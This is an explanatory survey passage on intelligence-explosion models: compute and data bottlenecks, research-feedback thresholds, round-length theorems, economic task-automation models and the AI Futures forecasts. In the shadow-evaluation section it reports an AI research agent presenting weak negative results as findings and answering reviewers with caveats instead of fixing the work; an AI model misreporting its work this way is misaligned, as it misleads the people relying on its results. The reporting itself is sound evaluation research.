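Even if limited computation caps how much extra research effort can speed up software progress, the cap could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. With labour and computation weighted equally, the same formula gives a twofold limit at σ = 0.5. So even if we were confident that σ is below 1, we wouldn't know whether the bottleneck allows decades of progress in a year.

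### Scarce data and stubborn tasks

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and a computer can check them. AI research has some of the same advantage because an AI can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improves, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment.

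AI that speeds up its own development could improve quickly at only some tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the capabilities that help improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. Only the first kind has to improve for the feedback loop to continue. AI could therefore improve rapidly at optimising software and proving theorems but slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

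Some parts of AI research may also be hard to automate. The simple model adds up all research labour as though enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. AI can progress by performing a larger share of the tasks or by doing more work per chip on those it already performs. If AI does 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed and people do the rest, total research output still has a limit. The limit is ten times what the people would produce alone if the tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and about 370 times with the degree of substitution Tadepalli considers most likely. An explosion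 doesn't require full automation, but the human share of tasks has to keep shrinking fast enough.

Efficiency has to improve quickly too, since otherwise a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns from both kinds of progress to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns from automating more tasks at 3.45, using METR's time horizons to infer how quickly the human share is shrinking. The estimate for efficiency was only 1.07. Both estimates were very uncertain, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

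Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations also leave out the need for experiments, which could only make an explosion harder. The more robust finding is that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. On these figures, how quickly AI gets cheaper at the tasks it can do is a more important unknown than the tasks it can't do, which many sceptics focus on. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

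### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Chan and colleagues begin their calculation after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when

returns to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

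They set the first term to 1, because algorithms had improved about threefold a year and research inputs had grown at about the same rate. For the third term, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which improving algorithms by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

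To see how close AI was to this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period. For the end, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, though the survey was about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself. Reaching 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

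The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount, since research also depends on computation. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would give only 2 to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

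The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. If research inputs still grew only threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is useful for showing what companies should measure, but it's too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

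### Testing AI as a researcher

A more direct approach is to have AI do research and evaluate the results. Developers have submitted AI-written papers for peer review, and one of three passed at a conference workshop in 2025. But peer review is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

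Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a stricter method they call shadow evaluation. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. It had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

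They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In each case it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its usage budget unused. None of the dozens of AI reviews it obtained for its drafts recommended acceptance. These reviews identified many of the problems the human graders later raised, but the AI mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

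The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model or set of tools.

Newer models have done much better on a narrower test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments and interprets their results. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip for each attempt. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task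 as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' results with 2.3 times less computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If that continued, AI could ease the bottleneck on experiments by learning more from the same chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

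A different measure from the same test showed no such acceleration. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', regardless of how much computation the models used, had doubled about every 15 months throughout. The acceleration was only in how soon AI reached good solutions, so a forecast based on the three-month doubling time assumes that speed matters more than the final result.

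The results of TasteVal and the shadow evaluations conflict less than they seem to. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, which accounts for some of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave their models a fixed problem and a score to improve, and chose tasks with quick feedback, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' models had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Nobody has published a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5, so it isn't clear how much of that gap remains.

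Companies' own records show how AI is used in everyday work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved had already risen from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These figures describe AI use within the company rather than a controlled test of one model, and the gap between them suggests that writing code is only part of research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But Chan and colleagues note that the newer GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If other work can't fully replace debugging, as in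 Tadepalli's model, such failures could slow research overall, however much code AI writes.

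## How the length of each improvement round shapes growth

The equations in the last section assume that every gain in software immediately makes AI a better researcher. In practice, a person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the improvement can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. Continuous equations leave it out, and Ord argues that singular growth is much harder to achieve when it is included.

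The length of an improvement round depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that supplies its tools and instructions in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this alone to run out quickly.

### Between exponential and singular growth

In the model dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential at p = 1 and reaches a singularity in finite time at any higher p. The singularity comes later as p gets closer to 1. Moravec (2003) calculated in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if k = 1 and A starts at 1, it comes at time 1 for p = 2, at time 10 for p = 1.1 and at time 100 for p = 1.01.

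Other equations do fall in between. The simplest is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. A squares at equal intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, but it is finite at every date.

Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the total time the doublings take. With dA/dt = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. With dA/dt = A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. But Moravec found that just squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back.

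Ord suggests how AI research might follow such an equation. If A is the number of AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The equation might not hold if ideas get harder to find, so Ord would have treated it as a minor point if improvement were really continuous.

### Counting the rounds

If each round lasts a year and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A starts from 1 and becomes infinite after one year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. Year-long rounds can't make A infinite by any given date, because only finitely many fit before it and each adds a finite amount, however large.

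Ord generalises this into a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of round n, growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and A grows without bound as the rounds continue

Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, but there is no singularity because the total time for all rounds is infinite. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds 1/n to A. This growth is singular because all the rounds together take only about 100 times as long as the first, even though A rises by only about 14 in the first million rounds.

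Most people would be far more worried by the example without the singularity. The theorem is about whether a model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a poor guide to how much happens in the next few years. Ord also warns that growth without a singularity could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

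The theorem shows why a falling doubling time is not evidence of an approaching singularity. Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it increases capability. If every round takes a month and squares capability, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the fixed round length rules out a singularity.

### Four years to infinity

A much older model shows how shrinking rounds could produce singular growth. It comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

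2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At year four, the computers have gone through infinitely many doublings.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to produce and test new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month, so the growth rate is constant after 46.5 months, or about 3.9 years. The table shows the results for other minimums.

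| Shortest possible round | Years until the pace is constant | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 | 16 times the start | 64 times |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 3.9 | 64 times | 262,000 times |
| 1 week | 3.97 | 256 times | 10^18 times |
| None | never | infinite | – |

All five paths are identical for the first three years, so data from those years could not be used to estimate the minimum round length. By year five, that minimum matters more than anything else in the model. A one-month minimum removes the singularity but still allows growth of more than 4,000-fold a year.

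Solomonoff's original calculation also included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall faster in proportion to the size of the computer science community, with AI included. If c is the size of that community, with humans alone counting as 1, his equations reduce to

dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

R is yearly spending on AI, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The c² term makes c reach infinity in a finite time, which Solomonoff calculated as 4.6 years with R = 1, 11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.5 years with R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but in the 11-year case he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

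These models can produce a singularity without assuming that computers improve exponentially. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, which is enough for a singularity if computers produce the new knowledge. If only the power or only the number grows, the result is ordinary exponential growth.

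### Can retraining keep getting faster?

Training time is the obvious limit on how short a round of software improvement can be. A new leading model took about three months to train in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Developers could shorten this by using some of their efficiency gains to train an equally capable model faster, instead of a better model in the same time.

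The note estimates that, without retraining, software has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining it has to double about six times, because developers use one doubling to halve the training time, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

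The central estimates of Chan and colleagues imply that the pace doubles after every 2.6 doublings of software. If retraining adds one more doubling, the pace would double after every 3.6, and the tenfold acceleration they calculated would take about 23 months instead of 17.

This assumes that developers shorten training gradually as AI takes over more of the research. In a second calculation, training still takes 100 days when the research becomes fully automated, and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Software then goes to infinity in about 16 months, roughly three times the five months it would take if new algorithms took effect immediately. If training takes 30 days at the start instead of 100, reaching infinity takes twice as long as it would with immediate effect.

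All these calculations let training time shrink towards zero, which is why they can still end in infinity. Ord considers it very unlikely that any important loop can become that short. The 20% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much retraining slows the early acceleration, but it doesn't apply once training runs reach their minimum length.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion with a minimum round length might go through four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

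The one-month example fits this pattern. Growth accelerates for 3.9 years and then settles into monthly doublings. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, these doublings would bring speed close to the ceiling in roughly 15 months.

The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount, capability grows linearly once rounds reach their minimum length. The ceiling on capability could also be much lower than people imagine when they discuss superintelligence. Even an optimal neural network might fall well short of the best possible use of the same hardware, and AI may lack the data to learn some skills.

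### When improvements arrive at random

So far each round has had a definite length, but no one can predict exactly when a discovery will come. Li and colleagues modelled improvements that arrive at random, each multiplying capability by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement is inversely proportional to A^(p−1), so waits tend to get shorter as capability rises. They set p − 1 to 0.39, using Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β, and started from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

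With 10% improvements, each wait is on average 3.6% shorter than the one before. The average waits therefore add up to a finite total, so the model is certain to explode at some point, as it would for any p above 1. The date of the explosion is still random because it depends on the sum of many random waits. The early waits affect it most because they are the longest.

| Size of each improvement | Mean time to explosion | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
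|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of many small improvements, unusually short and long waits for them mostly cancel out. With a few big improvements, the waits cancel out less, and an early explosion becomes more likely even though the mean date is later. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, as the model defines it.

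As the explosion approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but stays just as large relative to the time left, even for someone who knows every parameter. This is because, after each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If improvements are doublings, the expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 10 to 32 months when doublings take 4.5 months, and two to seven weeks when they take a week.

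Li and colleagues calculate that if a safeguard takes a year to prepare and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability, preparation has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. Their example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to meet that target.

They also tested what happens if improvements help research only after a fixed deployment delay. With a three-month delay, the size of the AI workforce over the next three months depends entirely on capability that already exists, so both the workforce and the progress it can make are finite. The same is true of every later three-month period. The singularity disappears for any fixed delay, however short, which agrees with Ord's theorem. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, capability would still eventually square about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that every improvement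 is delayed, so it doesn't cover systems in which some improvements, such as better prompts, help research immediately.

### Why the average wait can be infinite

Randomness in discoveries matters less in the long run than uncertainty about p. In the continuous version of the model, the time to explosion is about

6.5/(p − 1) months

The wait is 17 months for p − 1 = 0.39, 14 years for 0.039, and 139 years for 0.0039. Someone unsure of p should give some probability to values very close to 1. Each range of values ten times closer to 1 is about ten times less likely, but the wait is ten times longer, so every range adds about the same amount to the mean wait. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the mean is infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every p above 1.

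The typical wait can still be short. Li and colleagues tried one illustrative distribution for r, which gave a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When r exceeded 1, the median wait was 17 months, and only 7% of waits were longer than ten years.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues also asked how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see before distinguishing an explosion from steady exponential growth. This observer records the exact date of every improvement, and knows both the starting rate and how strongly progress would accelerate if it were accelerating. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

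n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = (p − 1) log(1 + h)

Here h is the size of each improvement and z depends on the acceptable error rate. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645, and with h = 0.1 and p − 1 = 0.39, ℓ is 0.037. The formula gives about 29 improvements, and an exact calculation gives 30. These improvements take on average about 11 of the 17 months before the explosion. This example illustrates how hard detection is and is not a forecast of when an explosion would happen.

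The observer needs to see so many waits because their lengths vary a lot at random. The thirtieth wait averages about a third the length of the first, but a single wait that short would not be unusual under steady growth. With 1% improvements, the ideal observer could decide after 6.6 months, with ten months left. If each improvement were a doubling, the decision would take 17 of the 19 months.

Real observers would be slower because they wouldn't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. In the 10% example, observers would need 46 improvements, which would leave about three months.

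Ord is even more pessimistic about confirming that growth is singular. If monthly growth were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Yet many people who saw those first three months would conclude that a singularity was coming. Any finite stretch of data is compatible with both singular and non-singular growth, because returns can change later. Li and colleagues' observer can decide between them only because they allow just two curves, both specified in advance.

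Ord recommends that companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies already know how long their training runs take. With these reports, outsiders could see whether rounds were still getting shorter without inferring it from noisy capability scores.

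## Models of the whole economy and its bottlenecks

The feedback models covered so far mostly describe AI companies alone and take their supply of chips as given. But most of the money for chips comes from the rest of the economy, which should grow as AI does useful work. Economists have built models that include this wider feedback loop. Most of these models represent work as a long list of tasks and AI progress as a rise in the share of those tasks that machines can do.

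### How one slow task limits output

Imagine a firm that writes reports, each of which takes an hour of analysis and an hour of interviews. AI makes the analysis a hundred times as productive. A report now takes 1.01 hours, so the same staff can write 1.98 times as many, and interviews take up 99% of their working time instead of half. Even if the analysis took no time, they could only double their output.

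In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower ones, such as many services, expand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) combined this observation with a model of automation. They suggested that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good people become at everything else.

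The report-writing firm is an extreme case, because no amount of extra analysis can replace an interview. Most models let tasks partly replace one another, to a degree measured by σ, as with researchers and computation earlier. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks a times as productive, and workers can move freely to the other tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

[1 − s + s·a^(σ−1)]^(−1/(1−σ))

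The table applies this to the case where s is one half.

| σ | Output if AI makes half the tasks 100 times as productive | Output if AI does them without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the report-writing firm) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.61 | 4.0 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.67 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. If people still do a share h of the tasks, the ceiling is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times the starting output. At σ = 0.5, if AI takes over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, so automation could continue for centuries and produce only ordinary growth.

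The ceiling disappears only when h reaches zero. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses this difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them to argue against explosive growth. But the ceiling gets very high well before h reaches zero. At σ = 0.5, it is 100 times the starting output when AI does 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it does 99%. Bottlenecks can therefore keep growth ordinary only if people keep doing a substantial share of the tasks for a long time.

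### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023) extended Cotra's biological anchors to build the first detailed model of this kind that also included AI's contribution to AI research, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He called this period takeoff, but it ends at about the level where takeoff in the usual sense begins. A task counts as automatable once automating it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Automating 20% of tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

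Davidson's central guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 operations to train AI that could do every cognitive task and 10^32 to train AI that could do a fifth of them. The gap between the two is four powers of ten, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence for the size of the gap was weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five powers of ten. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two powers of ten.

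To close the gap, the model repeats a loop. The effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI workers then add to GDP and to research on software and chips. Higher GDP funds larger training runs, and better software and chips increase the effective compute that each dollar buys, so the next round starts with more effective compute. Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" when AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending would then grow much faster.

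He added these elements one at a time, which shows how much each one matters.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate from human investment alone | 8 |
| Human investment modelled in more detail | 12 |
| AI's own contribution added | 5 |
| Median when all the inputs vary | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because the inputs depend on one another. If AGI is fairly easy to train, the gap has to be small. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work. If so, AI would already be speeding up that research considerably when it reached 20% of tasks elsewhere. The middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Another run, published in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gave a median of 3.6 years.

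Davidson built bottlenecks into the model by setting σ at about 0.67 and reserving some tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI could replace. He guessed that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold but speed up research on chips about a hundredfold. He called this a wild guess, but if it is anywhere near right, technology could advance very quickly while the economy grew much more slowly.

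The simple eight-year estimate assumed that effective compute would grow about threefold a year. At the 10.7-fold rate measured for the early 2020s, it would grow 10,000-fold in less than four years, even without further speed-up from AI. Davidson's speeds now look low, although some of the measured growth came from spending that can't keep rising so fast. His guess about the size of the gap is harder to check, because nobody has measured what share of tasks AI can readily do.

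### Letting the model choose the investment

Davidson chose the growth of investment himself, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. Adjustment costs prevent the planner from building everything at once. The faster the stock of chips grows, the more each extra chip costs to add.

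The planner invests enormous sums before AI produces much. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating all work even slightly sooner can justify a huge investment. Epoch AI reported that investment in computation could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, the economy grew at between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation.

Growth also sped up earlier than the modellers had expected. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that it could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at somewhere between 50% and 70%. *GATE* sets σ at about 0.61. With 30% of tasks automated, the formula above limits the total contribution of human and AI labour to about 2.5 times its starting level, which growth of 20% a year would reach in five years. Such growth can therefore last only if AI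 keeps taking over more tasks, so the result depends heavily on how quickly it does so in the model.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and that displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

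The default version, however, called for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 24% of world output and roughly a hundred times actual spending on computation. It also gave world output growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They took the investment gap as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, but acknowledged that investors may see obstacles the model leaves out. The gap is so large that the second explanation seems more likely. Epoch AI presents the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.

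Some of *GATE*'s simplifications make growth too fast. It leaves out shortages of training data and treats software as a full replacement for human labour in every task, including physical work that would need robots. Other simplifications make growth too slow. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, and software can't become many times more efficient within a year unless the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year.

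### Three loops

Better AI can increase the supply of AI labour by improving software, chip design or chip production. Software has the quickest feedback because improving it doesn't require manufacturing new chips.

Research may yield larger gains in chip design than in software. Davidson estimated in 2023 that each doubling of total research spending had produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If chips are still far from their physical limits, automating their design could eventually matter more than automating software research, though it would take longer to have an effect.

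The production loop works without new ideas. Output is invested in chip factories, the chips run more AI workers, and those workers produce more output. In an ordinary economy, such investment yields less and less because extra machines are little use without more people to run them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that AI that replaces labour can remove that limit. But on its own, the production loop usually leads to fast growth at a steady rate, because each factory's output is limited.

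*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better software raises the yearly gains from software research by 0.8%, and that 1% better chips raise them by another 0.3%. Suppose also that the yearly gains from chip research rise by 0.8% with 1% better chips and by another 0.3% with 1% better software. If only one technology improves, its yearly gains rise more slowly than its level, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1%, so growth accelerates and can become explosive, even though neither sector could achieve this alone.

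The general condition covers any number of sectors. It uses a table of how strongly each sector raises the yearly gains in every other. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. The loops can include money as well as ideas, because higher output pays for more research.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led growth to a singularity within six years. This suggests that the software-only models may be missing an important source of acceleration, since a software loop slightly too weak to produce explosive growth by itself may do so with a little automation elsewhere. But by Ord's theorem, growth can't become infinite in finite time if each round takes some minimum time, as building a chip factory does. The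 six years are better read as a sign of how quickly the loops could strengthen than as a forecast of infinite output.

Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This fits the formula for the ceiling, which rises slowly if AI takes over 1% of people's remaining tasks each year and extremely fast if it takes over half.

### The case for decades

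Many economists expect far less growth. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. If tasks combined in fixed proportions, as in the report-writing firm, a 2% gain would mean AI had taken over only about 2% of the work. Much of the gap between such estimates and *GATE*'s therefore comes from disagreement about how many tasks AI will do, and how soon.

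In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They expect more and more tasks to become automatable and people to move towards supervising AI. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, each with its own limits. A hospital, for example, has to learn where an AI system fails before relying on it, and then change its routines, training and legal responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

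Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2017 model, makes a related argument about "weak links": a product that depends on many steps is limited by the ones that nobody has improved. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2% with fixed proportions, and by only 6% even at σ = 0.67. A major advance in one field can therefore have little effect on GDP, and historical data support this. The Gradient cites research by Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson which found that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed American productivity growth.

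The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the software loop only requires AI companies to use AI in their own research, which they already do, and doesn't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting it. If AI improved rapidly only at AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues think is possible, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about GDP but wrong about how soon very capable AI could exist.

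They answer that AI developers also need experience from real use to improve their systems. AI research may also have its own weak links. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training divides its computing power between two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each process uses half the computing power, perfecting the one AI can improve will at most double overall efficiency. Progress would then come as a "growth spurt" that fades unless AI starts improving the other process too.

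The reply to Jones is that weak links may not stay weak. When past technologies took over some tasks, people moved to work that machines couldn't do. But if AI learned new tasks as fast as people moved to them, the human share of work could shrink towards zero. A single essential task that only people could do, or that the law reserved for them, would still limit economic growth. The dispute is mainly about the last few per cent of tasks, for which there is no evidence yet.

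### What economic data can settle

World growth of about 3% a year is already enough to reject the default version of *GATE* as a description of the present, but it is weak evidence about σ, which determines how high the later ceilings on output are. When AI does 1% of all tasks, the ceiling is 1% above the starting output with fixed proportions and 3% above it at σ = 0.67. Spread over several years, that difference would be hard to distinguish from the effects of recessions, wars and changes in interest rates. When AI does half the tasks, the ceilings are 2 and 8 times the starting output, and the difference would be obvious.

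Economic data are a better measure of how far automation has come. Davidson estimated that if AI had automated 1% of cognitive tasks, it would be adding about $0.5 trillion a year to world GDP. In 2023 the AI market was worth between $10 billion and $100 billion, so he put the share that AI could readily automate at under 1%. But revenue and GDP measure the work people have given to AI, which may be much less than AI could do.

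Spending on chips gives an earlier signal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and argue that a version of the economic loop is already running inside individual companies, where better AI brings in revenue that buys the chips for still better AI. But investors also pay for chips because they expect future profits, so rapid growth in chips doesn't prove that AI's own earnings could sustain the loop. A more direct measure would be the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI to do the research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it.

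## The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project has tried to combine capability trends, AI's help with research and limits on computation in a single model. Its members publish their own median forecasts and revise them every few months, so readers can see how each new piece of evidence changed their views.

Kokotajlo and colleagues started with a story, *AI 2027*, about a company called OpenBrain whose AI agents take over its coding and then most of its research. By mid-2027 the agents have made progress ten times as fast, and they go on to create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The story then splits into two endings, one in which development slows and one in which the race continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, using trend extrapolations, war games and expert comments, and their stated goal was predictive accuracy.

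A companion model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With every input set to its median, the model's forecast was January 2027. The group replaced the model eight months after publishing the scenario.

### Three stages

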